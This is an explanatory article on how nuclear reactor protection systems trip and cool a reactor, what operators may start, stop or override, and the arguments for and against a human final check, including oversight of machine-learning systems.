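# Human oversight of automated decisions in nuclear safety systems

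## How a reactor is protected, and which decisions are automated

Licensed operators oversee the automatic equipment that shuts down and cools a nuclear power reactor. The equipment acts first because some faults develop within seconds. The operators watch it, can start the same protective actions by hand, and under certain conditions can stop or replace an action it has begun. Engineers designed this arrangement around relays and analogue instruments, and newer plants use software for the same job. Machine-learning models now raise the question of how much of that job a plant could give to a system that learns its rules from data rather than following rules people wrote.

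### Why stopping the reactor does not end the danger

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them into the core stops the chain reaction. Inserting them rapidly is called a trip, or scram.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The fragments of the split nuclei remain radioactive and, as the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains, produce decay heat that the rods cannot stop. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for roughly 1,000 MW of electricity, the percentages in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* give 210 MW immediately after shutdown (7% of the earlier power), about 60 MW after an hour (2%) and 30 MW after a day (1%). These percentages are rules of thumb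 and vary between sources. The European Nuclear Society's *residual heat* puts the share in the first seconds at about 5%, or 150 MW.

Even the smallest of these numbers, 30 MW, is enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second at atmospheric pressure, or more than 1,100 tonnes a day. If nothing carries the heat off, the core heats up until the fuel melts, according to the training text *Calculation Of Decay Heat*. Designers allow for uncertainty in the decay heat calculation. For the EPR, a large European reactor, the reactor builder AREVA NP and the utility EDF added 15% to the calculated decay heat of the first half hour when they worked out how hot the fuel would get after a major loss of coolant (safety report chapter *Plant Characteristics taken into account in the Accident Analyses*, 2012).

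Protection therefore involves two jobs on very different timescales. Stopping the chain reaction takes seconds, while removing the heat takes days and then weeks.

### One automatic decision, from sensor to pump

Most power reactors are pressurised water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure (155 bar in the EPR) for it to stay liquid at over 300°C. If a small pipe breaks, water escapes and the pressure falls. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes a typical case in which the reactor trips at about 1,860 pounds per square inch (128 bar) and the signal for emergency cooling follows at about 1,760 (121 bar). The steps below follow the hardware in the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text on reactors by the American manufacturer Westinghouse.

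1. Several sensors, four in this example, measure the pressure. Each has its own signal path, power supply and cable route, and a sensor together with its path is a channel. In each channel an electronic switch compares the reading with a preset limit. When the reading passes the limit, the switch turns its output off.
2. The loss of voltage releases a relay in each of two separate logic cabinets. One channel on its own changes nothing further. When a second channel also switches off, the logic cuts the current to the coils that hold the trip breakers closed. This is two-out-of-four voting: one faulty sensor can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a shutdown.
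3. The breakers open. There are two of them in series on the power supply to the rod drives, one for each logic cabinet, and either one is enough to break the circuit.
4. The rod drives lose their grip and the rods fall into the core under their own weight.
5. The pressure goes on falling and passes the lower limit. The logic now energises a set of master relays. Each of these switches up to four more relays, which start pumps and open valves, and emergency cooling begins.

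Steps 2 to 4 work by removing power, so a failed power supply pushes the system towards a trip. Emergency cooling, however, needs power to operate its relays and pumps.

The times are short at the start of this sequence and much longer at the end. NRC's *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times* lists a limit of 1.15 seconds for one US plant's response to high or low pressure. By the usual definition, this interval runs from the sensor to the loss of power at the rod drives. The drives then take a moment to release the rods, which *Accident Analyses* (2018), from the safety report of the V. C. Summer plant in South Carolina, counts as part of the total delay before a trip. In the EPR, the rods take at most 3.5 seconds to fall, or 5 seconds during an earthquake. These figures come from different designs, so their sum, about five seconds without an earthquake, is only an indication.

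Emergency cooling has no single response time, because a large break empties the system faster than a small one. If the plant has lost its connection to the grid, the pumps must also wait for diesel generators, for which an NRC study of pipe breaks cites a required start time of 10 seconds. The EPR trips at 135 bar and its pumps start at 115 bar, but even the stronger pumps can inject water only once the pressure has fallen to somewhere between 85 and 97 bar. The protection equipment therefore also releases steam to cool the plant at 250°C an hour. Calculated from steam-table temperatures, the full cooling step takes a little under eight minutes.

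The same EPR chapter describes automatic actions beyond the reactor trip itself. After any trip signal, valves close the larger of the two parallel feedwater lines to each steam generator, but close the smaller line only on a steam generator that requires it. After a loss of coolant, the equipment also switches off the main circulation pumps, because stopping them later could drain the core faster. However, when radioactivity in a steam line indicates a leaking steam generator tube, the signal only raises an alarm, and an operator must decide whether to trip the reactor.

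### Control, protection and their separation

All of this belongs to the protection system. *Amendment to SECY-98-294* (Travers, 1999) uses a definition from a 1971 standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Under that definition, the protection system includes everything that generates the protective signals, from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that act on those signals. The pumps and valves are not part of the protection system, but they belong to the wider class of safety systems.

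Another set of equipment runs the plant from minute to minute. At V. C. Summer, for example, automatic controllers adjust the control rods, the water level in the steam generators and the pressure of the coolant. The control system is designed to keep the plant near its target values, and the protection system acts when the plant moves too far from them. Designers keep the two apart so that a fault in the controllers cannot disable the protection system. The separation is not total, because some Westinghouse controllers use signals from the protection sensors. These signals pass through an isolating amplifier, which stops electrical faults from travelling back into the protection system. A broken protection sensor can still cause a disturbance by sending a controller a false reading. According to the NRC manual, the protection system must then work despite a further, independent failure.

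A plant has other automation besides control and protection. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied operators with the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Their paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* lists five kinds of automatic device in one plant simulator: controllers, protections, interlocks that block dangerous actions, limitations that keep operating values within bounds, and programs that switch groups of components in sequence.

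Three design principles recur throughout the subject.

Redundancy means having more copies of a part than the job needs. Each separated copy of the protection equipment is called a division. Westinghouse uses two divisions of logic, which it calls trains. The design for South Texas Project (STP) units 3 and 4, two planned boiling-water reactors, has four divisions of sensors and logic and two more divisions for tripping the reactor by hand.

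Diversity means doing the same job by different means, so that one fault is unlikely to defeat both. The NRC lists the diverse actuation system of the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse reactor, separately from the protection and control systems. *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, by Tuite and Carvajal of Westinghouse, reports that this backup runs on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure for one task, at the Chinese AP1000 plants Sanmen and Haiyang. A system can be separate without being diverse. When the US operator Constellation Energy Generation (CEG) analysed a digital upgrade, it found that one trip on reactor water level was independent of the protection system but ran on a programmable controller, which made it too similar to count as diverse.

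Defence in depth means placing several layers of protection between a fault and the public, so that if one fails, the next can still prevent or limit harm. The layers include careful normal operation, automatic protection, emergency cooling, a sealed containment building and, last, evacuation plans.

Risk studies indicate how much a plant's safety depends on its protection system. According to the NRC manual, failures of this system contribute only 6.3% to the sequences that end in core damage at the US plant Surry, and 1.3% at Sequoyah, another US plant. The contribution is small because the equipment rarely fails. If the system never worked, the estimated risk would be multiplied by 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah, a measure the manual calls the "risk achievement factor". Any change to the technology inside the system has to preserve that reliability.

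### Three kinds of automation

In protection systems built from relays and analogue circuits, the wiring determines the rule. For example, the current stops if two contacts out of four open, and changing that rule means rewiring a cabinet. A relay protection system for a large Westinghouse plant contains about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts in fourteen cabinets. Solid-state electronics reduced that to six cabinets and cut the time for testing each train's logic from four hours to about one, but the logic was still a fixed circuit.

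With programmed software, engineers first specify the rule: the computer should compare a pressure with a limit, count the channels beyond it and send a signal when there are two. They then write that rule in code, which others can check against the specification. Travers pointed out that the 1971 IEEE standard offered no specific guidance on replacing analogue protection with digital. The rule he put before the NRC's commissioners made a newer standard compulsory for new plants and left it voluntary for existing ones.

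Engineers build a machine-learning model from data instead of writing its rule themselves. They collect past readings of pressure, temperature and flow, often labelled with what was happening in the plant at the time, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the data. Such a model might detect a leak from a combination of small changes before any single reading passes its limit. But it has no line that corresponds to "trip at 135 bar", so a reviewer has to judge it mostly by how it performs on test cases. The chain from sensor to pump described above does not use machine learning.

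The term "digital" can cover a fixed electronic circuit, a written program or a trained model. All three can turn a pressure reading into an on-off signal, but engineers can offer different evidence for each.

### The control room and the final check

At a US plant with one reactor at power, federal rules require a shift of at least two senior reactor operators and two reactor operators. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed person must be at the controls. The reactor operators work the controls, and the senior operators direct them. An engineer called the shift technical advisor supports the crew during abnormal events. Other operators, who don't need a licence, check and operate equipment out in the plant.

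The licence belongs to the individual and is valid only for a named plant. The NRC issues it after medical and written examinations and an operating test. Part of that test normally takes place on a full-scope simulator, a working replica of the control room driven by a model of the whole plant. The licence lasts six years, during which the operator must keep passing requalification tests. Only licensed operators and trainees under direct supervision may handle the controls that change the reactor's power. The licence makes a particular person answerable for actions at the controls, which an equipment certificate cannot do.

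A final check, in the sense used from here on, is a person who can start a protective action, or stop or replace an automated decision, before its effect is irreversible. Seeing an alarm is not enough; the person needs the means to act and the time to do so. For most of the faults it analyses, *Accident Analyses* lists "manual" beside the automatic trip signals, and for a misaligned control rod a manual trip is the only one listed. (The rules for manual actuation, which means starting a protective action by hand, come in the next section.)

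People can be involved in three ways. A human in command uses a system that acts only when activated, such as the manual reactor trip switch. A human in the loop approves key decisions, as when a computerised procedure proposes a step and waits for approval. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and may intervene.

These terms fit single decisions better than whole plants. In a 1998 simulator experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classed six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classes by counting what the automatic devices and the operators had actually done, and found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. They concluded that such scales can mislead designers, which is a reason to ask, for each action, who can start it, who can stop it and how long they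 have.

The crew is on the loop for the automatic trip only in a limited sense. The rods are down after about five seconds, too soon for anyone to judge whether the trip was needed, let alone prevent it. The crew can, however, trigger a trip manually if the equipment fails to do so. Emergency cooling runs for hours, so an operator has time to start a pump that did not start, or to switch off one that the core still needs.

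## What operators may start, stop and override

The same design rules govern starting and stopping a protective action, but they make stopping one harder. A US crew can start any automatic protective action with at most a few switches. Stopping one takes several deliberate steps, and some controls for blocking an action have no effect until the plant has reached a suitable state.

### Starting an action by hand

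US regulations give legal force to two IEEE standards. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Diversity and Defense-in-Depth* (2015), plants whose construction permits were issued between January 1971 and May 1999 may follow IEEE 279, the 1971 standard that defines the protection system. Later plants must follow the 1991 edition of its successor, IEEE 603. The IEEE withdrew IEEE 279 in 1984, but it remains in the regulations because the NRC did not want to make owners rebuild plants that had met the rules in force at the time.

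The basic rule on manual actuation, clause 4.17 of IEEE 279, requires that operators have a means of starting each protective action for the whole system. No single failure may prevent the action from starting, and the manual route must depend on a minimum of equipment. Regulatory Guide 1.62 (AEC, 1973), issued by the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, explains how to meet this clause.

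Under the AEC's guide, a manual command for a whole system must set off everything that the automatic signal would set off, including the supporting systems, the valve movements and the interlocks. The switches for these commands must be in the control room, within easy reach. Some in the industry had argued that a separate switch for each pump and valve would be enough, since such switches use very little equipment. The AEC disagreed because an operator who starts an injection pump with its own switch may still have to open the valves in its path and start the systems that support it, in the right order.

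Manual controls should also bypass most of the automatic system. The AEC preferred the two to share only the last devices in the chain and the equipment they drive, because a switch that feeds into the automatic logic is useless when that logic has failed. It also allowed them to share the sequencing logic if operators had individual switches for the components.

NRC staff reviewing digital designs for new reactors found that the manual and automatic routes shared equipment. They proposed connecting manual controls downstream of the digital system's outputs. In NRC's transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009), the chairman, Charles Brown, compares this to "putting a switch right in the power lines". Such a switch would still work if every computer upstream had failed.

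The same proposal replaced "system level" with "division level", the wording of clause 6.2 of IEEE 603. Brown explained that if a single switch controls all four divisions, one fault in it could prevent a manual start. With a switch for each division, three still work if one breaks, although the crew has more to do. The NRC issued the revised guide in June 2010 (NRC, *Final Regulatory Guide*, 2010).

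### Letting the action finish

Once a protective action has started, it must run to completion. IEEE 279 defines a protective function as including "the initiation and completion of the protective action" (quoted in NRC, 1999). Clause 4.16 of the standard states the requirement, and Regulatory Guide 1.62 applies it to actions that a person starts. IEEE 603 has the same rule in clause 5.2.

Completion here means that the equipment has carried out the command. The rods are in, or the pumps are running and the valves are in position, though the accident itself may last much longer. Designers usually meet the rule by latching the command, so it stays on after the reading that caused it returns to normal. Without a latch, emergency cooling could raise the pressure above the limit, switch itself off, let the pressure fall and start again.

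An operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. Read strictly, this rule would forbid a pump that stops by itself when a vessel is full and restarts when the level drops. Engineers voting on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603 raised this point. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, reports that the responsible subcommittee changed the text to clarify which control actions the rule allowed. Clause 5.2 of the 1991 edition prevents a protective action from lapsing by itself but also lets operators intervene deliberately.

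The machinery's design also gives priority to finishing a safety action. Protective devices normally switch off pumps and diesel generators when they detect a fault. After an emergency start, according to NRC's *Issue 110 Equipment Protective Devices Engineered Safety Features*, the system automatically bypasses all but a few essential devices. The bypassed devices only raise an alarm in the control room. Designers accept the risk of losing a pump so that a minor or false fault signal doesn't stop it while the core needs water.

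### Why removing protection is harder than adding it

According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, operators have two controls for emergency cooling, and can use either one at any time to trip the reactor and generate the actuation signal. But they can block the automatic signal for low pressure, as they must for a normal shutdown, only once the pressure is below a set value. If the pressure rises past that value again, the block is removed automatically. A trip that protects the reactor during startup works in a similar way. Operators can block it only once the neutron level has risen far enough for other instruments to take over, and it comes back automatically when the level falls.

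Written procedures add further conditions. Before a crew at a Westinghouse plant stops emergency cooling, it typically has to confirm that the coolant is safely below boiling point, the steam generators can remove heat, the pressure is stable or rising, and there is enough water in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure. Because all four conditions must be met, one misleading reading should not be enough to justify stopping the pumps. Operators at Three Mile Island stopped them because of such a reading in 1979, while the core still needed them.

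A rough calculation with invented prices shows why this imbalance makes sense. Suppose an unneeded trip keeps a 1,000 MW plant off the grid for a day. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses $1.2 million. Suppose also that blocking a needed trip leads to an accident costing $10 billion. If p is the probability that the trip is needed, tripping is the cheaper choice when

p × $10 billion > (1 − p) × $1.2 million.

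This holds for any p above about 1 in 8,000. Other layers of protection would often prevent the accident. If they did so 99 times out of 100, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 80, and an operator would still have to be almost 99% sure that the trip was unnecessary before blocking it made sense. Few people could be that sure in the first minute of an unexplained alarm.

The argument is weaker for emergency cooling than for a trip, because a trip leaves the plant in a state it is built to reach often, while cooling equipment that starts unnecessarily can itself disturb the plant. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells reviewers that a complete failure to act may not be the worst case. If one division of emergency cooling starts while the displays wrongly show a full start, operators may need longer to understand and correct the situation than if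 nothing had started. Designers therefore have to analyse spurious actuation too, and operators need a way to end it.

### When a plant may depend on a person

Whether operators may act by hand is a separate question from whether a plant's safety may depend on their doing so. *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, an early set of proposals, divides operator actions after an accident into required, optional and unplanned. Required actions are the critical ones because the safety analysis depends on them, or "credits" them, as engineers say.

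Whether a safety analysis may rely on an operator's action depends mainly on time. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) sets the minimum time a design must allow the operator before the analysis may count on the action. If the action is needed sooner, the designer must either automate it or change the plant so that events unfold more slowly. The minimum times include a safety margin and apply to accidents that cause an automatic trip. They are for designers, and ANS excluded their use for setting how fast crews should work in procedures or training. A 2019 successor adds methods for validating and tracking how long manual actions take at a plant.

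Several countries use a simpler rule that the design must not rely on operator action for about the first 30 minutes. German practice requires automatic equipment to manage a design-basis accident for that long without help. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic protection for faults that develop faster than that. The EPR's accident analysis does not count on any operator action from the control room in the first 30 minutes, or out in the plant in the first hour. Operators may still act sooner under all of these rules.

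A fixed limit is easy to check and gives a crew time to think, but it ignores how hard the task is. Half an hour is more than enough to press a labelled switch but may be too short to trace a leak through conflicting readings. The US approach can allow shorter times, so it relies more on trials with real crews. The AP1000 allows much more time than either approach. According to NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, its passive safety systems, which rely on forces such as gravity, should work for 72 hours without operators or outside support.

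### Two accidents with different clocks

The first example is the sudden break of one of the largest coolant pipes in a pressurised water reactor. The figures are typical and vary between plants.

- **About 1 second:** falling pressure produces a trip signal. The loss of water also stops the chain reaction, because the water slows neutrons to the speed at which they split uranium most easily.
- **10 to 20 seconds:** tanks of water under gas pressure start to empty into the reactor. They need no signal, since their valves open when the pressure in the reactor drops below that in the tanks.
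- **20 to 40 seconds:** the emergency pumps deliver water, even if they had to wait for diesel generators.
- **A few minutes:** water covers the core again.
- **20 minutes or more:** the storage tank runs low, and the pumps have to draw water from the floor of the containment building instead. At many plants operators carry out part of this change by hand.

Automatic equipment starts the cooling after a break, and operators change the water supply later on. If no water arrived, the core could overheat before a crew had time to respond. A 3,000 MW reactor produces 150 MW of decay heat in the first seconds. If all of that heat stayed in 100 tonnes of fuel and cladding, each degree of warming would take about 30 megajoules, so the temperature would rise by roughly 5°C a second. Starting from 700°C, the cladding would pass the US limit of 1,204°C in about 100 seconds, and the hottest rods would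 pass it sooner. The crew would have to notice the break, agree on what it was and start the pumps within that time, and many people would need longer just to read the alarms.

Operators may be able to do more before such a pipe break than after it. The NRC guidance gives the example of an applicant who relies on operators to detect a leak before the pipe fails. The applicant would have to support this with an analysis of the pipe, the leak detectors and the procedures.

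A steam generator tube rupture develops more slowly. In a steam generator, reactor coolant flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water outside them. If a tube breaks, radioactive coolant at about 155 bar leaks into the steam side, which is at perhaps 70 bar. The steam lines lead out of the containment building, so the leak bypasses one of the main barriers. The reactor trips within minutes, and emergency cooling starts when the coolant pressure falls far enough.

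In older designs, the automatically started emergency pumps then keep the reactor's pressure high, which keeps water flowing through the broken tube. Operators have to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it, cool the reactor through the others, lower the reactor's pressure and finally stop the emergency pumps. The leak ends when the pressures on both sides of the tube are equal.

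If the tube leaks 30 kilograms a second and the damaged steam generator has room for 60 tonnes, the generator fills in about 33 minutes. After that, water can enter the steam line and escape through a safety valve, which may then stick open. The leak slows as the pressures on either side of the tube converge, so crews may have longer, but a mistaken diagnosis could use up much of that time.

This accident is why a protection system cannot simply prevent operators from stopping it. If no one could switch off emergency cooling, the plant would handle a large break well but a broken tube badly. The EPR's designers reduced this conflict by choosing emergency pumps that cannot inject water at the pressure that opens the main safety valves on the steam side.

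### Manual controls as a backup to digital protection

When a plant replaces analogue protection with software, one error copied into every division could disable them all. The plant may therefore need a backup that does not share the error, and manual controls can also serve this purpose. The NRC's instructions to its reviewers are in Branch Technical Position 7-19 (BTP 7-19), which also covers the risk of partial starts. Revision 9, of May 2024, implements a policy that the NRC's commissioners approved in May 2023.

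The policy requires the applicant to assess the whole plant for common-cause failures in the new digital system, and to analyse each one with realistic assumptions, a risk study or both. The applicant must then show that the failure is reasonably prevented, that the plant can cope with it or that it adds little risk. If the applicant cannot show any of these, the plant needs a diverse means of doing the system's job, either automatic or manual. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to disable.

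The 1993 policy required a diverse means for any common-cause failure that could disable a safety function. A failure can now be dismissed as a small risk if it raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million and the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million. An applicant can show this by assuming that the failure is certain to happen and calculating how much the plant's risk rises.

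The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, objected that the guidance pushed applicants towards this assumption or other high values, which could distort the results. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff replied that there was too little experience with digital systems to estimate confidently how often such failures occur. Assuming the worst can exaggerate a risk, but a precise probability based on little data would be a poor reason to leave out a backup.

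An operator action counts as the diverse means only if the crew has enough time to take it and a human factors evaluation shows that it is feasible and reliable. In practice, evaluators compare the time available with the time crews need, including a margin, and test the result with operators on a simulator. The displays and switches must also be within reach, work in the conditions of the accident and be unlikely to fail with the digital system, which rules out a switch that sends its command through the failed computer.

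The fourth point applies even where an automatic backup exists. Operators must be able to actuate the most important safety functions from the control room and see whether they are working. For existing US reactors these typically are:

- control of the chain reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- the amount of coolant in the reactor
- isolation of the containment building
- integrity of the containment building

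The plant must have procedures for these actions and train its operators in them. The equipment's quality must be adequate for the job, but it does not have to be hardwired or meet the full standard for safety equipment. The IEEE clauses on manual actuation apply alongside the policy, and some require controls of the same quality as the protection system. A plant can therefore have two sets of manual controls, or one set that satisfies both requirements.

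The policy also lets an applicant propose an alternative to independent controls in the control room, if the design is equally safe. This matters for new reactors that may need little from their operators. Reviewers would still generally expect the actions to be feasible, the people to be trained and the equipment, wherever it is, not to share the digital system's faults.

BTP 7-19 is guidance for reviewers, and applicants may meet the regulations in another way. The requirements could change soon, because an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance, with final rules due by November 2026.

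### Departing from the licence in an emergency

The plant's licence allows operators to stop emergency cooling according to procedure. It also includes technical specifications, which state what equipment must be available and the limits within which the plant may run. But an unforeseen accident might require a step that these specifications forbid, such as connecting two systems that operators must keep apart.

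The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a reasonable departure from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. The action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, at a time when no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Saving equipment or avoiding a shutdown is not a sufficient reason. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. A separate rule requires the plant to report a departure from its technical specifications to the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour.

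The test depends on what is apparent at the time, so a decision does not become unlawful just because engineers find a better option a week later. This protects a senior operator who has minutes to choose. It also means the regulation relies on that person's judgement in situations for which no one has written a procedure.

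## Arguments for and against a human final check

The rules described so far assume that a reactor is safer with a person backing up the automatic equipment. People defend that assumption on four grounds: plants get into states nobody foresaw, people and machines fail for different reasons, someone must be legally accountable for a decision, and the public would not accept the risk otherwise. Each argument depends on a factual claim that may be true of some decisions in a plant but not others.

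### States that nobody listed

1. Designers cannot list every state a plant might get into.
2. Automatic equipment responds properly only to states its designers allowed for.
3. People can reason about a state that nobody listed.

Therefore a person should be able to start, stop or replace what the automatic equipment does.

The claim about automatic equipment is weaker for a reactor trip than for the actions that follow it. A protection system can trip the reactor without a list of possible accidents, because it reacts to high pressure whatever the cause. Such a list matters more when the right action depends on the cause. After a steam generator tube breaks, for example, operators eventually have to stop pumps that they would need to keep running after a large pipe break.

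The argument also applies to AI. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point out that AI in power grids and other infrastructure can handle variation like that in its training data, but may act unpredictably when failures cascade in a way the data never contained. Engineers often cannot back up such a component with a conventional program, because if one could work out the right answer, they would probably have used it instead of AI. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard therefore expects that an AI system in trouble would usually hand over to a person.

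The person making the final check may not be able to take over when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away the practice operators need to do this. She found it ironic that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks the designers could not automate. One of these is taking over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.

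An operator who has only watched a process for months may have lost the timing needed to adjust it smoothly, and may make it swing back and forth around its target. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has to take over at once also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge described manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

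Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the owner installed a computer because it decides better than a person, an operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

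Her paper draws on studies of process plants and aircraft, and does not measure how reactor crews perform. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends her argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. It argues that supervising these programs for long periods weakens the judgement needed to supervise them.

Nuclear operators train extensively on full-scope simulators, which can keep known skills fresh. But instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and giving operators practice with unfamiliar events. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their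 operators rarely have to step in.

The case for a human final check depends on whether operators have enough time and recent practice to reason well. Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, but less effective when they are. A well-trained crew may therefore be a good safeguard an hour into a slow accident but a poor one in the first minute.

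### Failing for different reasons

1. Automatic equipment fails because of broken parts and design errors.
2. People fail because of stress, tiredness and misunderstanding.
3. Causes as different as these seldom occur together.

Therefore a person and a machine together fail less often than either would alone.

A human final check applies the principle of diversity, which uses different means of protection so that a single cause is less likely to defeat them all. However, human and automatic failures are less independent than they look. Operators learn about the plant largely through instruments, and a misleading reading can deceive both them and the automatic equipment. Operators may also stop looking for errors because the equipment works so well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that automation bias, the tendency to accept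 a machine's output without independent checking, is especially likely with reliable systems. If a machine is nearly always right, it is rational to pay attention to something else. Protection systems rarely fail, so a crew may be poorly prepared when one does.

Designers can make the human check less dependent on the automated system. One way is to provide displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail along with a digital protection system, as the US requires. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire the most important readings directly to the control room and use software displays only for detail. Crews can also work more independently of a computer's advice. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for some time before they decide seems to partly counter the influence of a machine's recommendation, although people like such systems less.

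The argument for a human final check is much stronger for a power to start a trip than for a power to stop one, but it does not distinguish between them. If either the machine or the operator can start a trip, a needed trip is missed only when both fail. If the operator can also stop the trip, a single human error is enough to undo a correct action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people who oversee AI systems can introduce errors of their own, which good oversight also has to reduce.

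The value of a human final check depends on how often the same cause makes both the machine and the person fail. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on how many automation errors operators catch.

### Someone to answer for the decision

1. The law allows work that affects reactor safety only if someone can answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for a decision.
3. A person can answer for a decision only if that person could have changed it.

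Therefore a person should have the final say over decisions that affect safety.

British nuclear licences legally require that only suitably qualified and experienced people perform duties that affect safety, and that such people control and supervise operations that may affect safety. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, quotes both conditions. US law goes further by licensing operators individually.

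However, making a person responsible for a decision does not give them control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest operator can take the blame for an accident, and so protect the technology, despite having had only limited control over what the technology did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

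One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she looks at what led to those actions. The control room had no direct reading of a water level the operators needed to know. Managers had workers cut corners when testing valves, and kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Designers, managers and regulators had all shaped what the operators could see and do. The commission described these wider problems too, so the unfairness lay partly in which findings the press and later accounts emphasised.

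People who have no real choice may also feel less involved in the outcome. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This result suggests that operators with only nominal control may not behave as if they were in charge, although it concerns how people feel and cannot settle who deserves blame.

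A defender of the argument can reply that Elish's cases show misplaced responsibility, which is no reason to give up on assigning it. Operators can answer for the decisions they control, while the company and its designers answer for the rest. The British conditions already do this in part by putting the legal duty on the company that holds the licence. The people who chose and approved the limits in advance can best answer for a trip that is over in five seconds. The legal requirement for a responsible person therefore doesn't always call for a final check in the control room. That depends on whether the person named could have changed the outcome, which an investigator has to establish separately for each decision.

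### What the public will accept

1. Nuclear plants can operate only if the public accepts the risk.
2. The public accepts the risk only if a person is in charge.

Therefore a person has to be in charge, even where this adds little to safety.

Bainbridge expected people to keep a role in automated plants partly because the public "will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". She gave no evidence for this, and in 1983 few people had much experience of such systems.

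This argument applies equally to an operator who can't do anything. People would then be accepting the plant because of a false belief that an accident would expose. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a commentary from the *Financial Times*, warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues also worry that human oversight serves to make imperfect AI systems look legitimate.

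Still, a plant's owner can truthfully say that automatic equipment trips the reactor and that trained people manage what follows. The argument then depends on whether the public would accept a plant described this way, or one with no operator at all. Answering that requires surveys and experience.

### The case against

The simplest objection to a human final check is that people are too slow. Bainbridge thought operators were essential, but she accepted this objection for the fastest failures. Her example was the pressurised water reactor, which can fail within a few seconds and without warning. She wrote that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

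ONR bases its 30-minute rule on the premise that operators are most likely to make errors immediately after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The rule is meant to limit the damage from such errors. ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR counts the time from when the control room receives the signal that protection is needed, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) counts from the event itself, which may be earlier.

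The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants operators to be able to act immediately if a safety system fails. Fast protective actions should not wait for human approval, because people respond too slowly, but that is a poor reason to remove the manual switch.

People also cause accidents. In NRC's *Item B-17*, a review of whether plants should automate more operator actions, the staff assumed in 1982 that operator error accounted for 40% of a plant's total risk. They assumed the following failure rates:

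| Who or what acts | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Automatic safety controls | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| Trained operators, stressful early period | 1 in 100 demands |
| Trained operators, later period | 1 in 1,000 demands |

On these numbers, an operator is a hundred times as likely to fail as the automatic controls in the early period, and ten times as likely later. The numbers were rough assumptions, and the staff described the uncertainties in their analysis as very large. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements. By then plants had better training, their own simulators and symptom-based emergency procedures, which tell a crew how to respond to readings such as falling pressure before anyone knows the cause.

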